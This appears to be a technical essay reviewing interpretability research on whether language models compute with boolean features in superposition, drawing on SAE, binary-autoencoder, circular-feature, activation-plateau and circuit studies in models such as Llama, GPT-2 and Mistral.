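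In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were active at least once.

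The count of 300 depends partly on the method, because a larger penalty would give fewer active features. Other SAEs use a rule called TopK, which limits the number of active features in advance by keeping only the k largest strengths on each token. The unexplained variance could also contain features that are not sparse.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes.

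In 2026 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

### Rounding the strengths

An SAE can give a feature any strength f_i from 0 upwards, and the scale is arbitrary because doubling f_i and halving φ_i gives the same reconstruction. A boolean feature would therefore have a strength of either 0 or some other fixed level, not necessarily 1. Its measured strength could still vary somewhat around that level, because interference adds noise to each reading.

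The error from treating an active feature as simply "on" depends on how much its strength varies. If the strengths have a standard deviation of c times their mean, replacing them all with the best single value leaves c²/(1 + c²) of their mean square unexplained. This is only about 1 percent when c is 0.1, but 25 percent when the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested rounding on SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. Their binary SAEs and transcoders select the k largest feature strengths and set the positive ones to 1. They trained the SAEs and transcoders with this step in place, so the feature vectors could adapt to it. In the transcoders, the vectors could also have any length, so each feature had its own fixed level when on.

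When Quirke and colleagues inserted the reconstructions into the 135-million-parameter model, the binary versions raised its next-token loss more than the continuous ones did. So the strengths of the SAE features carry information that later layers use. The model's own features may still be on or off, because a single SAE feature may combine several of them.

Weak activations often mean something different from strong ones. One continuous feature responded to Python documentation strings when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, but at lower strengths it also responded to many other kinds of text. A threshold would make this feature easier to describe but would discard whatever its weak activations contribute.

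Quirke and colleagues found that binary features were easier to describe on average. They had a language model write a description of each feature and then use it to predict where the feature was active. In the smaller model, the binary features' advantage disappeared when the researchers weighted features by how often they were active. In a single run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, binary features still scored higher after weighting, with 0.80 versus 0.66 on one test and 0.70 versus 0.67 on another.

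How strongly a feature is active seems to matter less for detecting whether a concept is present. Quirke and colleagues trained classifiers that used only a few features to recognise concepts in text. They write that binary features did worse than continuous ones on this test before fine-tuning, but in their results binary features scored lower at only one of the four layers. At layer 9, for example, binary features scored 66.9 and continuous ones 60.3.

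*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction error between a binary autoencoder and ordinary SAEs. It used a different training objective, based on entropy, so the amount of error that rounding adds depends at least partly on the method. Similar reconstruction error also doesn't show that the model's features are binary, since several binary features can together approximate a graded one.

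### Days on a circle

A feature may also need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its values splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For example, a feature for latitude and longitude can be split if the two are independent, and a feature for dog breeds can be split if each breed has its own direction and no two breeds occur together.

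To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the groups for days of the week and months formed circles in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The researchers found few other clear examples and couldn't tell whether models have few such features or their method missed others.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, close to chance, although it has the circle too. In the two larger models, they moved the activations at the starting day's token to another day's point on the circle and set the part of those activations outside the circle to its average.

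At layer 8 of Mistral, this made the answer for the new day more likely than the original answer by an average of 2.58 in log-odds, or about 13 to 1. With the plane that the SAE had found, the average was 2.01, or about 7 to 1. In early layers, changing the circle alone worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector. The result doesn't depend on the SAE, because Engels and colleagues also fitted circles directly to the activations.

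### What a boolean encoding would need

If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, we can place day k at an angle of k/7 of a full turn. To find two days after Friday, we add 2/7 of a turn to 4/7 and get 6/7, which is Sunday. A network that represents each angle by its cosine and sine can do this with four products:

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

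The dot product of the result with each day's point is 1 for Sunday, 0.62 for Saturday and Monday, and negative for the others. The answer is the day with the highest value, and it stays correct as long as the angle is off by less than half a step, or 25.7 degrees.

Llama's MLP layers can compute these products exactly. Each neuron outputs SiLU(u)·v, where u and v are linear functions of the layer's input and SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. Because SiLU(u) − SiLU(−u) = u, two neurons are enough to compute u·v.

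| | Circle | Boolean features |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the day | 2 numbers | 7 bits, one of them on |
| Representation of the number of days to add | 2 numbers | 7 bits, one of them on |
| Operations | 4 products | 49 ANDs |
| Neurons, without superposition | 8 gated neurons | 49 ReLU neurons |
| Reading the answer | Find the nearest of 7 points | Add the 7 ANDs for each answer |
| Operations for 12 months | 4 products | 144 ANDs |

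The circle is compatible with binary features, because its seven points can be the vectors of seven boolean features in two dimensions, with one active at a time. The reading is 1 for the active day and 0.62 for its neighbours, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. But boolean constructions treat overlaps between feature vectors as unwanted interference. On the circle, the overlaps encode the order of the days, and the addition relies on them.

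### How Llama adds

The intervention by Engels and colleagues showed that the model can take the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces that they could copy from one prompt to another with a predictable effect on the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month's subspace changed the answer as predicted more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the layer had combined the month with the number to add. The circle of answers became clearly readable at the final token only in layers 22 to 25.

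They also copied the result from month prompts into ordinary addition prompts. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month.

The model represents the sum as a point on each of several circles. A circle with period T represents the number n as an angle of n/T of a full turn, and Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 2, and the circle with period 2 shows that the sum is even.

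Most of this computation depends on only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86 percent. These interventions don't rely on SAEs. However, to steer the answer by changing the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times larger than normal, so the circles are probably not the only information that later layers use. The researchers studied only this model.

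On whole numbers, a circle with period T has only T points, so the circle with period 2 is effectively a boolean feature. A boolean version would need 4 ANDs for period 2 and 25 for period 5, and the two results together determine the last digit. Combining the last digits directly would take 100 ANDs. Llama's representation of numbers is therefore more structured than a list of boolean features, even though each circle takes only a limited number of values here.

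### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Monday's point on the weekday circle slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, in which case seven boolean features could not capture it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, they moved a weekday's activations around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28 and on the next-token probabilities. Small movements near a day had little effect, but the output changed quickly between two days. The network therefore treats a range of positions as nearly the same day, much as an error-correction layer would.

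Some of this pattern comes from the output, where each day has its own token. When Gupta and colleagues excluded weekday tokens from the output, the pattern weakened but remained. They caution that researchers don't fully understand what causes such regions of low sensitivity.

The tests of time itself are clearer. Adding a clock time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. The model therefore stores the time of day mostly outside that plane.

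Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't produce activations in the gaps between the days either. The activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days but moved towards the centre. Their distance from the centre was 21 to 27 percent smaller for an even split than for full commitment to one day. This is good evidence that the choice of day is discrete but the strength of its representation is graded and meaningful, so a boolean description would lose the difference between "always" and "usually".

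In ordinary web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text moved all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared movement, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

Weekdays are naturally discrete, so they are a favourable case for the boolean theory. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, for concepts such as age, temperature and colour in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Open-ended quantities tend to lie along a line instead of a circle, and Bhalla and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gurnee and colleagues as an example.

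When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one value to another, the output probabilities also changed gradually, even between Wednesday and Thursday. Gupta and colleagues found similarly smooth changes when they moved activations between weekdays at layer 28, and they attribute this to how few layers remain before the output to sharpen the difference. They have not applied their test to colours or other continuous concepts, so it is unclear whether those also have preferred values.

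### Dense features

The boolean theory also requires that few features be active at once. Templeton and colleagues report an average of just under 300 active features, which is a tiny share of millions but enough to cause a lot of interference. If 300 active boolean features are stored along random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the error in each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.17. About 1,900 of every million absent features would then have readings above 0.5.

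Computing with that many active features requires a much wider layer. With a million features, increasing the number of active features from ten to 300 raises Li and colleagues' lowest requirement for pairwise AND from 1,370 dimensions to about 71,000. The true number of active features could be lower, because an SAE may split one feature of the model into several. It could also be higher, because the SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained.

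Some features are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes SAE features that raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. In the model's final layer, 21 of these were dense, meaning active on more than a tenth of tokens, and they made up 20 percent of that layer's dense features. The letter features were dense only in the final layer, so they probably help to prepare the output.

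Dense features interfere with the reading of other features less than we might expect. A feature that is always on adds a constant to every reading, and a bias can subtract it. A feature that is active on a share q of tokens still adds noise after its average is subtracted, with variance proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. With 10,000 dimensions, 105 features that are each active on a tenth of tokens add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

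Dense features are more harmful to computation. In the sparse layer for universal AND, an active dense feature cancels the bias of every neuron that reads it, so those neurons then respond to any single other feature they read. If each neuron reads 5 percent of the features, 105 dense features would cancel the bias in about 41 percent of neurons on a typical token. A network could avoid this by reserving about 1 percent of its 10,000 dimensions for dense features and keeping them out of the shared neurons.

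The number of dense features researchers find depends strongly on the method and the model. In layer 9 of the smaller SmolLM2 model, Quirke and colleagues found no continuous transcoder feature active on more than a tenth of tokens. After they made the features binary, several were active far more often, including one on more than half of all tokens, and these dense features were hard to interpret. By contrast, the entropy-based training in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* produced sparse binary features.

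### Replacing a graded feature with many boolean ones

A defender of the boolean theory can argue that a graded or circular feature is only a group of boolean features, each covering a small range of values. SAEs divide up manifolds in a similar way. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found that individual features responded to limited regions of a manifold, with considerable overlap. For calendar years, some features responded to a particular final digit and others to the decade.

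The number of boolean features we need depends on the accuracy we want. Representing a value between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.01 takes 50 boolean features, one for each range of values. On a circle where every angle is equally likely, seven boolean features can explain 93 percent of the variance, and 18 can explain 99 percent. Two graded features, the cosine and the sine, explain all of it. The number of boolean features also grows quickly with dimension. Ten levels for each of three properties of a colour would take 1,000 boolean features, one for each combination.

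More compact codes need fewer features, but more of them are active at once. The table below compares three ways to represent a number from 0 to 99.

| Encoding | Boolean features | Active at once | Gates to add two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per number | 100 | 1 | 10,000 ANDs |
| One feature per value of each decimal digit | 20 | 2 | 100 ANDs for the last digits and 200 for the tens and the carry |
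| Binary digits | 7 | 3.2 on average | 32 gates, over several layers |

In practice, SAEs need more features than these counts suggest. Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant features, far more than the number of dimensions it occupies. Different training runs may also divide the same manifold differently, in which case the boundaries between ranges would be properties of the SAE rather than of the language model.

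The SAE features in these groups are also still graded, because their strengths rise and fall smoothly along the manifold. Rounding would remove that variation too, and when Quirke and colleagues rounded activations, dense features appeared. They suspect that information from the weak activations moved into these features. If so, a boolean approximation can reduce sparsity as well as accuracy.

A large advantage of the approximation is that it tolerates interference. With five active features of strength 1 in random directions, a graded reading with a typical error of 0.01 takes about 50,000 dimensions. Fifty boolean ranges give the same accuracy if the noise is low enough to identify the active range. Noise of 0.1 is low enough, because a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is then five standard deviations from either value. Keeping the noise at that level takes only about 500 dimensions.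 Later layers can also round the readings back to 0 or 1, so the error doesn't grow with depth.

Computing with the ranges takes many more operations. A network can multiply two graded values with one product, but a boolean network with 50 ranges for each value needs 2,500 ANDs. Llama's circles for numbers are a compromise between graded values and ranges, because each circle has few enough points to tolerate noise and the network can add on each one separately.

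## Do language models show what the boolean theory predicts?

If language models compute with boolean features in superposition, probes should find logical combinations that a model has no use for. Small changes to activations should barely affect the output, and unrelated computations should share neurons. Researchers have evidence on all three predictions, but much of it also fits other theories.

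### Reading XORs from LLaMA

A random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, and therefore every XOR, so a linear probe might read XORs that a model never needed to compute. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to disprove such a claim but ended up supporting it.

Marks used about 3,000 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and its negation, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement has three binary features: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. Marks took LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained probes on 80 percent of the statements and tested them on the other 20 percent.

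A probe that scores 75 percent on an XOR may have learned only the OR, which gives the same answer for three of the four combinations. But Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on every XOR tested, including "starts with Alice" XOR "contains not". The result also held when the names came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

"Is true" XOR "contains not" is one of the less surprising XORs because it is the same as whether the named city is in the named country, which the model has to work out anyway. The combinations with "Alice" are a better test because the model has no obvious use for them.

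Models don't always make arbitrary XORs readable. One reader of Marks's post tried "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model, with 100,000 training examples. Probes scored above 90 percent on each feature but at most 75 percent on the XOR, though the reader called the result preliminary. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes beat 75 percent only in the last layer and at one point in training.

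### Where the XORs come from

The random-layer theorem suggests that XORs are a by-product of nonlinear layers. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within LLaMA's parameters, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of its statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75 percent. Marks concluded that chance probably wasn't the explanation.

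This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that few features are active. In a random layer, the squared error of an AND reading is of order s²/d. With s = 300 active features and LLaMA's d = 5,120 dimensions, that is about 18, so noise would hide the signal. The estimate is rough, because many features may be constant across such similar statements and add no noise.

Another reader's experiment with random MLP layers supports the same conclusion. The inputs were vectors of +1s and −1s, so no feature was ever off. XORs were readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, which allows fewer distinct features at a given width.

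Marks and the readers discussed three other explanations:

- **Useful features add up.** A model may compute many features that correlate slightly with the AND of "Alice" and "not". A probe can combine these weak signals into an accurate reading. Marks thought this the most likely explanation, but was surprised that it could give nearly perfect accuracy.
- **Features affect each other.** Two features may rely on the same attention head, where they compete for attention weight. "Alice" would then look slightly different when "not" is present, and a probe could detect the difference.
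- **Models compute combinations in advance.** Early layers can't know which combinations later layers will need, so they may compute many and leave most of them unused.

Only the second explanation treats the XOR as a form of interference, so only that one connects it closely to superposition.

The XORs were also weakly represented. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth component onward. This may explain why a probe for truth that Marks trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements. If the probe had relied equally on truth and on the XOR of truth and "Alice", its accuracy on "Bob" statements should have fallen to about 50 percent.

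### Readable or used?

A probe can read a feature that has no effect on what the model does. If a model's answer depends only on whether a statement is true, a probe might still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not" at every layer, even though removing that XOR would leave the answer unchanged. Shi and colleagues therefore rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and require an intervention for claims near the top.

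Marks trained probes but didn't intervene on the XORs. To intervene on one, a researcher would have to change its value while keeping both original features fixed. The XOR's direction will overlap with other features, so the researcher would also need to test an equally large change in an unrelated direction as a control.

The XOR results are therefore weak evidence for the boolean theory. They show that layers combine features nonlinearly, which almost any theory of neural networks would predict. They also can't show that the model's features are binary, because Marks chose properties that have only two values.

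### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

If language models correct interference as the deep boolean constructions do, they should also be insensitive to small changes in their activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*.

Heimersheim and Mendel used texts of ten tokens and changed the last token's activations just before the second layer. In the main test, they rotated the activation vector in a random direction without changing its length and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau.

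When the perturbation started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. The difference between real and random starting points disappeared when the perturbation was applied to the twelfth and last layer instead, which suggests that the plateau comes from the layers in between.

The boolean theory can explain a plateau this wide. Suppose 30 features are active in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, with random feature vectors of length 1. The typical error in an absent feature's reading depends on the length of the activation vector, so rotating the vector by 40° doesn't change it. The readings of present features fall to cos 40°, or about 0.77, of their original strength, which is still above a threshold halfway between 0 and 1.

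Rotating the activation vector towards an absent feature's direction should have a much larger effect than rotating it towards a random one. The vector has a length of about √30, so a rotation of just over 5 degrees raises that feature's reading to 0.5. The plateau should therefore end much sooner in feature directions than in random ones, if later layers use the feature.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported evidence for this, but Heimersheim now thinks a flaw in their comparison may explain much of the difference they found. In their experiment, moving towards another real activation, which should turn on only a limited number of features, changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Lee (2024) found that the directions included subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better baseline.

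### Other causes of plateaus

A commenter under the GPT-2 post argued that any accurate model should have plateaus. Similar texts produce similar activations and usually have similar continuations, so the model has to give nearly the same output everywhere near a real activation. This requirement doesn't apply near random vectors. The argument doesn't depend on superposition or boolean features. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment can't distinguish between models with and without superposition, but replied that the argument doesn't explain how a model produces the plateaus.

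Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually changed one text's early activations into the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's for most of the way, then switched abruptly. For others, it changed at a steady rate.

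The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. Keeping the attention outputs fixed had little effect on them, while keeping the MLP outputs fixed removed them completely. This fits the theory, in which MLP layers correct errors.

Rounding can build up across layers, without any single layer having to do it. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that MLP layers are more sensitive near the boundary between two plateaus than elsewhere, and that this effect multiplies across layers. If each layer stretched distances near the boundary by 10 percent and shrank other distances by 10 percent, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of about 400 over 30 layers.

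Layer normalisation is another possible cause, because a given change affects its output more when the activation vector is short, and the vectors are shorter near the boundary. A version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation had almost the same plateaus. However, its developers removed normalisation from a trained model and then trained it further, so a model that never had normalisation might behave differently.

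*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak et al., 2024) found that these stable regions were missing from untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. The regions also seemed to correspond to differences in meaning. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain them, but they could still come from accurate prediction in general.

A more specific prediction failed. If SAE features are the units a model corrects, an artificial activation built from a realistic set of them should have a plateau too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024) found that such activations lack the plateaus of real ones. This may be because SAE features are not the model's own features, or because the artificial combinations were unlike any that occur in text. In the second case, the model would correct errors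 only for familiar combinations, whereas the theory's constructions work for all or nearly all sparse combinations.

### Does the model correct errors feature by feature?

Error correction for superposition has to remove interference while keeping the features. A model that does this should therefore react more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and four other models.

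The researchers estimated feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each pair of directions, they rotated the activation at layer 2 along the first direction, the second, and various mixtures of the two, and measured how far they could rotate it before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount.

Let u and v be the amounts of change along the two directions, each divided by the amount that ends the plateau on its own. The plateau for a mixture then ends roughly where

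uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the change matters, once each direction's sensitivity is taken into account. If p is greater than 2, an even mixture has to be larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) when the directions are equally sensitive.

| p | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 2.3 | 5% |
| 2.4 | 6% |
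| Infinite | 41% |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p ≈ 2.3 for the concept directions, and 2.40 for the pair "wealth" and "gender" in Gemma. SAE directions and directions found by searching for large downstream effects gave smaller values that were still above 2. Random directions and principal components gave about 2.

When p is 2, the response is a quadratic function of the change. Such a function can have at most d perpendicular directions with their own sensitivities, so it can't single out more features than there are dimensions. A p above 2 removes this limit, but doesn't show that the model has more than d features, because a network with d perpendicular features and a threshold for each would also give a p above 2.

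The effect is also small. If each feature had its own sharp threshold, the plateau would end when either u or v reached 1, which corresponds to an infinite p. The measured values are much closer to 2, the value for no preferred directions. Errors in the estimated directions may partly explain this. In a toy model with known features, p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the true ones. Gradual thresholds could also lower p.

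This is better evidence for the theory than the existence of plateaus, because a model that was merely insensitive to small changes could have p = 2. It supports error correction along particular directions, but it doesn't establish that features take only the values 0 and 1.

### Basins of attraction

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) took pairs of real activations from several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, drew a circle through each pair, and passed points on the circle through several layers. Points near each activation stayed relatively close together, while the layers stretched the space between the two activations. Each activation therefore lies in its own basin, a region that the layers contract relative to its surroundings.

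For comparison, they created synthetic activations by shuffling coordinates between real ones or by sampling from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Two synthetic activations usually shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones well in every model, scoring from 0.938 to 0.996 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Synthetic activations also lay in regions of low sensitivity, unlike the random vectors in the GPT-2 small experiment. The two studies used different models and measured sensitivity over different numbers of layers, so their results don't directly conflict. But low sensitivity to small changes may not be enough to identify real activations in larger models.

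As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their lengths grew at a rate closer to that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model gradually moving the synthetic activations towards more natural regions.

The results for refusal are closest to what we would expect of a boolean feature. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had two basins, one for refusals and one for compliant answers. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

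Two basins suggest that later layers treat refusal as a choice between two states, which supports boolean computation more specifically than plateaus do. They don't show superposition, because a network could reserve a dimension for refusal. A basin also doesn't have to represent a binary feature, since English, Chinese and Greek each had their own basin. The weekday experiments showed that activations belonging to one discrete choice can still carry different degrees of commitment to it.

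### Finding logic gates

Researchers also look for gates in the circuits of language models. Here a circuit is the set of components, such as attention heads and neurons, that produce a particular behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides such circuits into AND, OR and additive gates, which it distinguishes by combining two kinds of intervention.

In noising, researchers run the model on a normal prompt but replace one component's activations with those from an altered prompt. In denoising, they run it on the altered prompt and restore one component's normal activations. Suppose a component has two inputs, A and B, both 1 on the normal prompt and both 0 on the altered one.

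| Gate | Output after noising A only | Output after restoring A only |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 |
| OR | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| Additive, (A + B)/2 | Falls from 1 to 1/2 | Rises from 0 to 1/2 |

Noising one input at a time can miss both inputs of an OR gate, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Denoising one input at a time misses the inputs of an AND gate, because the input that is still noised keeps the output at 0.

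Whether a computation is labelled AND or OR depends on which prompts are treated as normal and which as altered. Exchanging the two sets swaps the labels, because the output of an AND changes from 0 to 1 only when both inputs do, but changes back to 0 when either input does. For example, an AND between "is a question" and "mentions a dog" is false when the prompt is not a question or does not mention a dog.

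The result also depends on the value that replaces an activation. A common method uses the activation's average over many texts. If A and B are each present half the time, their averages are 0.5. The one-neuron AND, ReLU(A + B − 1), then gives 1 with both inputs intact, 0.5 with one averaged and 0 with both averaged. Each replacement lowers the output by 0.5, as it would in an additive gate. For rare features the averages are close to 0, and the neuron looks like an AND again.

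A consistent AND label doesn't show that the inputs are boolean, because the product of two graded features behaves like AND when each feature is either fully on or fully off. Distinguishing a product from a boolean AND requires testing intermediate values.

Some features in attribution graphs look like conjunctions. These graphs show how strongly a transcoder's active features contribute to each other and to the output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

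The connections in an attribution graph aren't enough to identify which gate a feature computes. If two inputs each add 0.6 to a feature's total, a threshold of 1 makes it an AND and a threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR. To tell which it is, researchers have to know the threshold or remove each input separately. A transcoder may also use several conjunctions to approximate a more regular computation, such as Llama's use of circles to add numbers.

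Gates of this kind are some evidence that models combine features by logical rules, at least approximately. They provide little evidence about superposition, because a network can compute an AND without superposition by using a dedicated neuron.

### Do facts outnumber neurons?

To compute in superposition, a network must perform more computations than it has neurons. The usual argument that language models do this is based on fact recall, as in the "Michael Jordan" example. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and presumably stores more facts than that.

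However, one neuron can store several facts. A neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" can add his sport, team and nationality to the residual stream at once, and later layers can select the one needed to answer the question. With one neuron for each person or place and 20 facts about each, 36,864 neurons could store 737,280 facts.

The argument therefore holds only if a language model computes more distinct conjunctions than it has neurons, and storing more facts than neurons isn't enough. This is plausible for names alone, since many people share a first name or a surname, but it is an estimate. The model may also get some answers by adding up weak evidence from each name, without computing an AND. Fact recall is a good reason to expect superposed computation, but it doesn't measure that computation.

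### Circuits with few neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide evidence against the boolean theory's predictions. It found that individual MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Researchers have also studied prompts that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried out particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons could change the model's output. Unlike a probe alone, this intervention provides evidence that the model uses the intermediate results.

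The finding counts against dense forms of computation in superposition more than sparse ones. In Newgas's dense circuit and in random layers, nearly every neuron contributes to every AND, so a circuit for one task should include most of the layer. In the sparse layer with 10,000 neurons, each AND uses about 25 neurons and an input with five active features turns on only about 226, so a circuit for one task should be small.

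The key question is whether different tasks use the same neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, enough for about 4,600 separate circuits of 100 neurons each. It can probably do many more tasks than that, so some circuits must overlap. But overlap doesn't require superposition, because related tasks could share neurons that compute an intermediate result they both need. For example, choosing "is" and choosing "has" both depend on whether the subject is singular.

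A stronger test would be to find the neurons for many unrelated tasks and check how often they overlap. If two tasks shared neurons because of superposition, running both on the same token should cause errors that neither causes alone, and changing the shared neurons should affect both tasks. Arora and colleagues' results make this test practical, because a circuit of 100 neurons is small enough to compare with others. These results are compatible with both sparse codes that share neurons and a model that mostly keeps its computations separate.
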